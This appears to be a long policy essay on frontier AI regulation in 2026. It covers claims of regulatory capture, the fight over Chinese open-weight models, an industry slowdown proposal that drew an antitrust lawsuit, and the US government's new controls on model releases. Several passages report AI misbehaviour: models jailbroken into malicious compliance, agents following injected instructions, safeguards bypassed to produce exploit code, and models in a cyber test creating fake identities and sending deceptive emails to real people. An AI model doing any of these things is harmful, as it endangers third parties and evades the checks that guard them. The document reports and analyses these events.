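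Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a company would not circulate its ideal law. But he argues that a draft bill shows legislators what the company is asking for, so Anthropic must have been roughly content with this one. His practical point is persuasive, because a congressional office that receives bill text from a leading developer will probably treat it as a starting point, whether or not the chief executive has read it.

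### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Open-weight models are a better test of the protection theory than the state laws are, because they limit what closed developers can charge for simple work. A government that discouraged their use would be protecting OpenAI and Anthropic from competition, roughly as butter producers wanted to be protected from margarine.

In July 2026, David Sacks and Dean Ball, who had both shaped President Trump's AI policy, disagreed over official warnings against Chinese open-weight models. Sacks considered the leading closed labs a duopoly. OpenAI had hired Ball, the architect of the administration's AI Action Plan, in June to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*).

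The case for warnings rests on security. In September 2025 the government's AI testing centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on it were also about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had slipped into their task. A hospital choosing a model would want to know this, and the model's maker is unlikely to advertise it.

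The case against such warnings is that they can influence buyers far beyond the risk they describe. A company that reads that the government distrusts Chinese models may avoid all of them, even for work such as sorting invoices, where the danger is small. Suppose a closed model costs $7.00 per task and an open one that is good enough costs $1.30. A buyer scared away from the open model pays $5.70 more per task, and the closed developer collects the full $7.00. A warning that named a model, a version and a tested fault would cause much less unnecessary avoidance than one about Chinese AI in general.

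Ball's new job gives critics a reason to suspect any position he takes on open models, but his record on the subject began before OpenAI hired him. The 2025 Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open-weight models and told the government to test Chinese ones and publish the results. Sacks is an investor, and many investors own shares in companies that would save money by using open models. Neither man's interests show whether the warnings were justified.

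*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) describes an open letter that the chip maker Nvidia organised to defend open-weight models when the administration seemed to be considering restrictions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their absence had become the main news about the letter. Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a ban, but Masnick thinks the limits it wanted would remove most of what makes the models useful.

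The late signatures suggest that OpenAI and Google signed out of embarrassment. They also show that the two companies did not value restrictions enough to accept much criticism for them. Anthropic lost some goodwill by refusing. It has never released an open-weight model, so restrictions would hurt it less than they would hurt the others, but its stated worry about models that nobody can recall also explains the refusal. Nvidia had a commercial interest too, because anyone who runs an open model needs chips.

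### Checking the theory against the record

If developers were using regulation mainly to hold back competitors, they would likely support costly rules that those competitors must also follow, oppose exemptions for small companies, and want limits on substitutes. The leading companies would also tend to agree with each other.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Support for costly rules on competitors | OpenAI and Microsoft backed licensing in 2023; Anthropic sought state laws stronger than SB 53 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047; Altman rejected prior approval in 2025 |
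| Opposition to exemptions | No clear case | Altman and Amodei both favoured exemptions for small companies |
| Limits on substitutes | OpenAI and Anthropic warned officials about open-weight models in 2026 | OpenAI and Google signed Nvidia's letter; Anthropic says it opposes a ban |
| Agreement among incumbents | OpenAI and Anthropic both want a national law | They disagreed over SB 1047, and OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposing campaigns |

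The evidence that frontier developers seek rules to protect themselves is strongest for rules on substitutes for their products. In March 2025, OpenAI suggested that the United States and its allies consider banning models produced in China. However, it released open-weight models in August 2025, which a company determined to suppress such models would be unlikely to do.

The market-protection explanation is weakest on licensing. By 2025 OpenAI had many more serious competitors than in 2023, so protection should have been worth more to it, yet Altman argued against the approval system that could have provided it. His change of position fits the politics of the time, since licensing had support in Washington in 2023 and very little under President Trump. It also fits OpenAI's interest in releasing its own models without waiting for approval.

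Leading developers' support for exemptions is weak evidence against the theory, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue takes almost no business from a leader such as Anthropic. If the leading developers supported an exemption that lasted until a challenger had, say, a tenth of the market, it would be difficult to say they were using regulation to keep competitors out.

A simpler theory, that most large AI companies want rules that cost them little, explains more of the record. It accounts for the opposition to SB 1047, the lobbying in Europe and the preference for one national law over many state laws. It also accounts for Anthropic's draft bill, but not for its work on state laws that require more of Anthropic itself. Those laws cost Anthropic little compared with its revenue, however, and they may improve its reputation with cautious customers.

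### Evidence of pressure for weaker rules

Two academic studies of industry influence support this simpler theory. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss, 13 described lobbying and other advocacy, and 10 described influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The sample is small, and experts' worries don't prove what companies do, but overly strict rules were not the main concern of these people, who followed the subject closely.

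Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways in which companies influence or escape regulation. Two people then read each of 100 news articles and recorded which of these appeared. The researchers found 249 examples. The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

Those numbers are lower than the study's title might suggest, and they were affected by how the researchers chose the articles. Twenty-five articles came from a private forum where researchers shared news about capture, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum's articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The two readers also disagreed often. Before discussing their answers, they recorded exactly the same methods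 for 21 articles and no methods in common for 35.

The study's definition of capture is also much broader than the one that Carpenter and Moss defend. It includes breaking existing copyright law and exaggerating what a product can do, neither of which requires influence over a regulator. But none of the 27 methods is specifically a request for stricter rules that would hurt competitors. Such a request could count as lobbying, but it would fall in the same category as lobbying for weaker rules. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Arguments for lighter regulation were the most common kind in this coverage, but the study provides little evidence about how often companies ask for stricter rules.

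Weakening a rule, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, is as much a form of capture as using a rule to exclude competitors. Weakening a safety rule exposes people outside the market to more risk, while excluding competitors raises prices for customers. A company can try both at once, for example by asking for easy audits of its own models and a ban on a competitor's.

### Why the motive is hard to see from outside

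A company worried about safety might take most of the positions in the record, and so might a greedy one. Suppose an observer thinks Anthropic's main motive is equally likely to be commercial or safety. The observer also thinks a company with a mainly commercial motive would have endorsed SB 53 with a probability of 60%, and one mainly worried about safety with a probability of 90%. The endorsement then lowers the chance of a commercial motive only from 50% to 40%. If the first probability were 5% for some other position, and the second were still 90%, taking that position would lower the chance to about 5%. Few lobbying positions go against a company's commercial interests enough to be that informative.

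Motives can also be mixed. People who fear AI are more likely to join a company that talks about the danger, and the company can then use its caution as a selling point with banks and hospitals. Its staff can be sincere about the danger even as the company profits from their concern. People whose shares depend on an argument may also find it more convincing than they should, without noticing. Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, which would let developers discuss safety together, also attracts suspicion that financial interest has influenced the argument.

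Private documents are more informative than speeches because companies write them for a different audience. The leaked draft therefore counts against Anthropic's claim to be the developer that wants tough rules, though not in the direction Sacks alleged. Amodei's part in SB 1047 counts somewhat in favour of that claim, since he spent time rescuing a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, although his amendments also made it less burdensome.

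Amodei was answering Bullock, who had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about AI law and that it was time to judge the company by its actions. Amodei has since promised to lobby in person for strong rules, in the states and in Congress, over the coming months. A bill with licensed evaluators and standards that officials can tighten would burden Anthropic more than its October draft. If the bill also exempted smaller competitors, Anthropic's support for it would be harder to explain as self-protection.

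## Agreements to slow development: safety measure or cartel

Developers can also limit competition without a law, by agreeing among themselves. A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to compete less, usually by raising prices, selling less or dividing up customers. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that frontier developers should slow down so that safety work could catch up. Within a week, four subscribers sued, alleging an illegal agreement to improve competing products more slowly.

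### Why cartels tend to break down

Suppose three firms in the example market, each with a fixed cost of $8 billion, agree to sell only as much in total as two firms would. The price rises from 1.5c to 2c, and each firm's earnings before fixed costs rise from $11.1 billion to $16.7 billion. But if one firm secretly sells more while the other two keep to the agreement, it can earn $17.9 billion, and the other two earn $12.2 billion each. Once they notice, they can earn more by also selling more.

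High prices also attract outsiders. Without the agreement, a fourth firm would earn $6.25 billion, too little to cover its fixed cost. If the three members kept to their agreement after a fourth firm entered, the new firm would earn about $8.6 billion and make a profit, but each member's earnings would fall to $6.9 billion, less than its own fixed cost.

A government can stop a cartel's members from cheating by inspecting and fining them, and it can keep out new competitors by requiring a licence. The Civil Aeronautics Board did both for American airlines by controlling fares and refusing new carriers.

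A safety agreement needs the same support. A developer that pauses to test its model may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the pause achieves little if an outsider builds an equally dangerous model a few months later. Inspection, penalties and coverage of every developer help a slowdown last whether it is meant to prevent a disaster or to protect profits, so their presence in a proposal does not show which purpose it has.

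### A race between two developers

A slowdown limits how fast products improve, not how much each firm sells. Suppose two firms, A and B, share the example market. Each can spend $12 billion a year on development, or race by spending $18 billion for a model that buyers consider 50% better. If both make the same choice, each earns $25 billion before development spending. If only one races, it gets 60% of sales and earns $36 billion on the same basis, while the other earns $16 billion. The table gives their yearly profits after development spending in billions of dollars, with A's first.

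| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 13, 13 | 4, 18 |
| A races | 18, 4 | 7, 7 |

A makes more by racing than by slowing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and each makes $7 billion, although each would make $13 billion if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Firms that compete year after year can sometimes avoid a race. If B notices after a year that A is racing, and races every year from then on, A gains $5 billion once and loses $6 billion in every later year. This threat deters A only if B can find out what A is training and can still catch up. If AI does much of the work of building its successor, B may never make up a year's lag, and the threat would then not deter A.

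The public also has a stake in whether both firms slow down. If they do, buyers go without models that are 50% better, which costs them $100 billion × ln(1.5), or about $40.5 billion a year. A safer pace could be worth that. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage were $500 billion, slowing down would have to cut the yearly chance of such an event by about 8 percentage points to offset buyers' loss. If it were $10 trillion, a cut of 0.4 points would be enough.

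| Billions of dollars a year | Both race | Both slow, no safer | Both slow, chance of a $10 trillion disaster falls by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' combined profit | 14 | 26 | 26 |
| Buyers' loss from slower progress | 0 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Expected damage avoided | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Public's net gain, excluding firms' profit | 0 | −40.5 | +59.5 |

Firms that agree to slow development make the same profit whether or not the slowdown protects the public. The benefit to the public depends on whether the firms use the time to make their models safer or simply save the money.

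A slowdown may also help entrants. Development at $12 billion a year would still cost slightly more than the $11.1 billion each of three firms would earn. If slowing brought the cost below $11.1 billion, a third firm could enter, and the other two would have to persuade it to join the agreement or get a law passed that bound it.

### Amodei's proposal and the request for a waiver

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up AI development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety research.

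Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

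In the two-firm example, the evaluators would show each firm whether the other was racing, and the agreement would raise each firm's payoff from $7 billion to $13 billion. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cartel offers its members much the same thing, but a developer that sincerely feared a disaster would want it too.

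An antitrust waiver is official permission for cooperation that competition law might otherwise forbid. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

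Some senators had tried to provide an exemption before Amodei asked for one. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators including Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. Congress had still not enacted an exemption when the subscribers sued in September.

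President Trump rejected pacing because he thought it would help China, and called its premise a "sick conspiracy" (quoted in Grech 2026, *Dario Is Right*). His objection is the outsider problem again, because Chinese developers could keep racing while American ones slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too, since they would have weaker American models to distil and less to steal. This is plausible for developers that mainly follow American ones, but it would stop being true of any that caught up.

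In November Amodei put more emphasis on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The law would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

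The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days fits the two-firm example, because a firm loses more by slowing alone than by slowing with its rival. The proposed wait would burden leaders more than followers, since a company without a new frontier model has no release to delay, which makes it an odd choice for a cartel of leaders. A cap on everyone's rate of progress would be more suspicious, because it could preserve the firms' current ranking.

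Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to harm the company much, but one morning's trading can't show whether they expected a safer company or weaker competition.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

The subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September, naming Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google as defendants. They argue that the slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want the court to order the companies to stop and to award triple damages, which American antitrust law gives to people who prove such a claim.

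The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. It cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they had a legal problem. Stan notes that the complaint does not allege the safety concerns are fake.

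The subscribers will still have to prove that an agreement exists. Companies may lawfully copy each other's decisions if each makes its own choice, and two executives can both favour slower progress without promising each other anything. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work may matter more than the essay, depending on what the companies discussed. The subscribers also have to show that a slowdown happened and made their service worse.

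Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Such an objection would probably fail, because the Supreme Court decided in 1961 that railways had not broken antitrust law by campaigning together for laws that would hurt truck companies. Competitors may therefore jointly ask the government for a rule that protects them, even if a private agreement with the same effect would be illegal.

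### What antitrust law already permits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits and asking whether the companies could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way.

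| What competitors agree on | Possible safety purpose | Likely legal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Hardly any | Illegal whatever the reason |
| Output | Limiting the use of a dangerous capability | Usually illegal whatever the reason |
| Customers | Refusing people who misuse models | Illegal if companies divide customers; much safer if they share warnings and each decides alone |
| Training pace | Time for testing and safety research | Suspect and largely untested |
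| Security information | Fixing weaknesses before attackers use them | Usually lawful if it excludes prices and product plans |

Sharing security information is the easiest form of cooperation to defend, because it helps each company protect its customers and leaves all of them free to compete. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Developers can also publish safety research, and each can decide alone to delay a model, as Anthropic did.

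An agreement on training pace is much riskier because it restricts competition on quality. In 1969 the American government sued the main carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. They had allegedly delayed equipment that made cars cleaner, whereas AI developers would be delaying capabilities that may make models more dangerous. That distinction is morally sound but may not work as a legal defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the association's argument that competition itself was dangerous because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

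Shared safety standards are usually lawful, but companies can misuse them to exclude competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of its model code. The Supreme Court later allowed a plastic-pipe maker's antitrust claim. AI developers that wrote a safety standard together could similarly exclude open-weight models, which is a good reason to include the makers of those models and independent experts in writing it.

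In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. They can also use a 1984 law on joint research, which limits damages to the actual loss if they notify the government. That law generally does not protect a promise to do less research outside the joint project, so it would do little to protect an agreement to slow development.

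The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the development of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. One answer it offered them was that no exemption is needed because existing principles can already identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. The experts also considered whether regulators should give clearer guidance. These questions concern what the law can accommodate and do not settle whether slowing development is wise.

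### Whether the request is a ruse

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly in October, calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and says safety talks can go ahead under a suitable structure until there is real leadership in Washington. The law gives this objection some support. If companies can already share security information, publish research and delay their own models, an exemption would mainly help them limit competition. Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption also supports the objection.

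Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. But a company that wants everyone to slow down has reason to make both requests, because either could achieve that and the company can't be sure that either will be granted.

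The scope of the exemption is also in dispute. Amodei described a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The scope matters because a waiver that let the leading companies set each other's training budgets would help a cartel far more than one that only let them discuss a newly discovered attack.

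The best reply to Hanley and Rao is that legal uncertainty can stop useful cooperation even if a court would eventually allow it. The subscribers sued six days after Amodei's essay, and a company that wins such a case may still spend years fighting it. Advance approval from the Justice Department would solve only part of this problem, because it does not stop private lawsuits. An exemption would stop them, but this argument supports only an exemption that lists the permitted subjects, requires officials to attend meetings and expires after a fixed time, not one that lets developers decide among themselves how fast AI should improve.

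Karpf, a critic of technology companies' manifestos, would leave that decision to government. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A leader has an interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead, though it also loses more than its rivals if slowing lets them catch up. Karpf's practical criticism is stronger. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervision works because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators without that power could not stop a developer from racing, even if they reported it.

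A coalition of advocacy groups took a similar position in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. Such a law would need no antitrust waiver, because developers would be obeying the government rather than keeping a promise to competitors. It would also bind new entrants, so if it turned out to protect incumbents more than the public, it could last longer than a private cartel.

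Legislators would first have to decide what to limit. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has defined pacing well enough to enforce it. Legislators could limit computing power, the use of AI in research or the release of new models, and each limit would restrain different companies. A limit on computing power would mostly restrain the largest developers, while a long review before release would hurt entrants most.

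## How the US government came to control access to new models

Officials can also limit the release of models without new legislation. In the summer of 2026, the US government required a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's models, asked OpenAI to restrict one of its models to customers approved by officials, and drew up a review process that it declined to publish.

### Four kinds of control and the authority each needs

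A licensing law for frontier AI would let the government decide who may build or sell the most capable models. Preclearance would require the government to approve each model before release, as the FDA does with drugs. Either would need a statute, because an executive order directs government agencies and cannot by itself create a new legal duty for a private company. Congress has passed no such statute for AI models.

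An export control restricts the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreigners. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose these controls on civilian technology with military uses. The department can publish a general rule, or it can privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that certain exports now need a licence. According to the legal site Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

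Voluntary review needs almost no legal authority, because the developer agrees to it. The developer can lawfully refuse, but it has to consider what officials could do in response.

### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and offered it only to selected organisations. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials were following Anthropic's own approach when they later allowed a limited release of the next version.

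On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says that CAISI can test their models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. CAISI had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so the White House can easily change its leadership or role. Tom's Hardware reports that a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher lost the post of director after four days, and that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

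The administration was also drafting an executive order. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before its release to trusted partners. Some people in the industry wanted a limit of 14 days, and the signed order set it at 30.

The example market gives a rough idea of what those days are worth. The table shows one of its three firms. The firm has fixed costs of $8 billion a year, releases one model a year, and has nothing else to sell while it waits.

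| Wait before release | Earnings lost | Yearly profit left |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $3.1 billion |
| 14 days | $0.4 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 30 days | $0.9 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 90 days | $2.7 billion | $0.4 billion |

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave several departments 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary review framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they would choose together with officials. Because the 30 days come before this limited release, the public may have to wait longer.

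The order's disclaimer about licensing is narrow. It begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" and then lists mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits. The section therefore gave agencies no licensing power, but they kept any they already had under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those laws ten days later.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national, wherever they lived, access to either model without a licence. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened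 civil and criminal penalties.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The control formally applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write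 code showing how to exploit a weakness.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same weaknesses and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. If the result is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers. It would still have given officials time to check whether the method could unlock anything worse.

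The legal basis for the letter was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its parameters or code, as controlled technology. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely did not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. However, Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives some factual support to the concern about foreign military intelligence.

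On 18 June, House members asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process in the 2018 act (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later testified that no other agency had conducted a review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the department's letter. Lutnick withdrew the controls within weeks, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful, and another developer could receive a similar letter.

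### The terms of the withdrawal

The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases". He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

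Anthropic published its own list of commitments. For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give officials expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, and assign staff to work alongside government testers. It would quickly report serious ways to bypass its safeguards and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It also promised "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

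Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, but it also stops customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### Customers approved one by one

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the letter to Anthropic. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

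The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI sent the government names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that it had not expected officials to approve every customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes the arrangement as a short-term step that should not become "the long-term default".

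CAISI continued testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Three days later officials presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies agreed to the framework but the administration decided not to publish it.

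People briefed on the framework told reporters that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies conduct the review, so no single office is responsible for the decision. They keep the model in a secure environment and log who uses it. Even the developer's employees may have limited access during the 30 days. This would address the danger of using untested models internally, but could also interrupt the developer's research.

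Officials told companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch. Testing an earlier version would delay the release less, because the developer could continue training during the review. But the results might not apply to the model that customers receive.

The administration soon came under pressure to publish its framework. In August a group of senators asked it to explain its policy on limiting access and to work with Congress on a public framework set by statute (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026, on Senator Schiff's website). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right made a similar request in September. The White House's framework for testing AI models was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

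On 3 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that OpenAI had begun releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, again in phases. Staged release had thus continued beyond the short period for which OpenAI had accepted it in June. OpenAI had rated Astra's cyber risks as critical and had its own reasons for caution, so the phased release is not evidence that officials required it. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the government review OpenAI's president cited was voluntary.

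### The argument that this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, argues in five steps that the separate measures add up to a licensing system (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

1. The administration decides what standards new models must meet.
2. It decides who may use them early.
3. It decides when developers may release them to the public.
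4. Developers cannot safely refuse, because they saw what happened to Anthropic.
5. A system with these features is licensing in all but name.

The first premise is only partly established. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, but the June order doesn't let him fail one. Anthropic had to satisfy officials about one fault before they lifted the controls. This was a kind of standard, but officials applied it after release and to one company.

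The second is the best supported, because officials approved the organisations that could use Mythos 5 in late June and the first customers for GPT-5.6. For the third, the Center relies partly on an Axios *Scoop* report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for its July launch. A White House official denied this to Axios, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belong entirely to the companies.

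The official was right about the law, since OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 on 26 June without breaking any licensing rule. But the denial does not fit Anthropic's case, because Anthropic did need a licence and faced penalties if it acted without one. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI delayed a launch it wanted to make, unless the company thought ignoring the request would hurt it more than waiting.

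The argument then depends on the fourth premise. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. If those requests came before the letter, a refusal led to compulsion within days, and OpenAI would have noticed. But officials who sincerely thought the model was dangerous would also have asked first and then used whatever legal power they could find. The Pentagon had also already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so another company might have received gentler treatment.

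The GPT-5.6 preview counts as de facto licensing because OpenAI waited for government consent that no law required. It is harder to prove that a lasting licensing system exists. The clearest test would be for a developer to release a covered model without the review, but no leading company has much reason to try this.

The arrangement has critics beyond the administration's political opponents. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market research organisation, also calls it a "de facto licensing regime". Dean Ball, whom OpenAI hired in June, has described an "informal" regime without consistent rules. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

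### The security case for review

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. A developer that misjudges such a model can harm people who never agreed to the risk, and it has a commercial reason to be optimistic about its own safeguards. Another reason for outside testing is that Britain's AI Security Institute, Nolan reports, recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cyber tests in July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6's top version. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards, so ordinary customers would not see the same behaviour, but someone who stole the models might.

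Early access can also help defenders. Suppose a bank needs 20 days to find and repair the weaknesses that a new model can exploit. If the bank gets the model on the same day as everyone else, attackers have up to 20 days to use those weaknesses, but with 30 days of early access it can finish the repairs before attackers get the model. The benefit disappears if existing models can already find the same weaknesses, which is why Anthropic's comparison matters so much to the June case.

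In May more than 60 of the president's allies urged him to require that potentially dangerous models be tested and approved before release, according to a letter published in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

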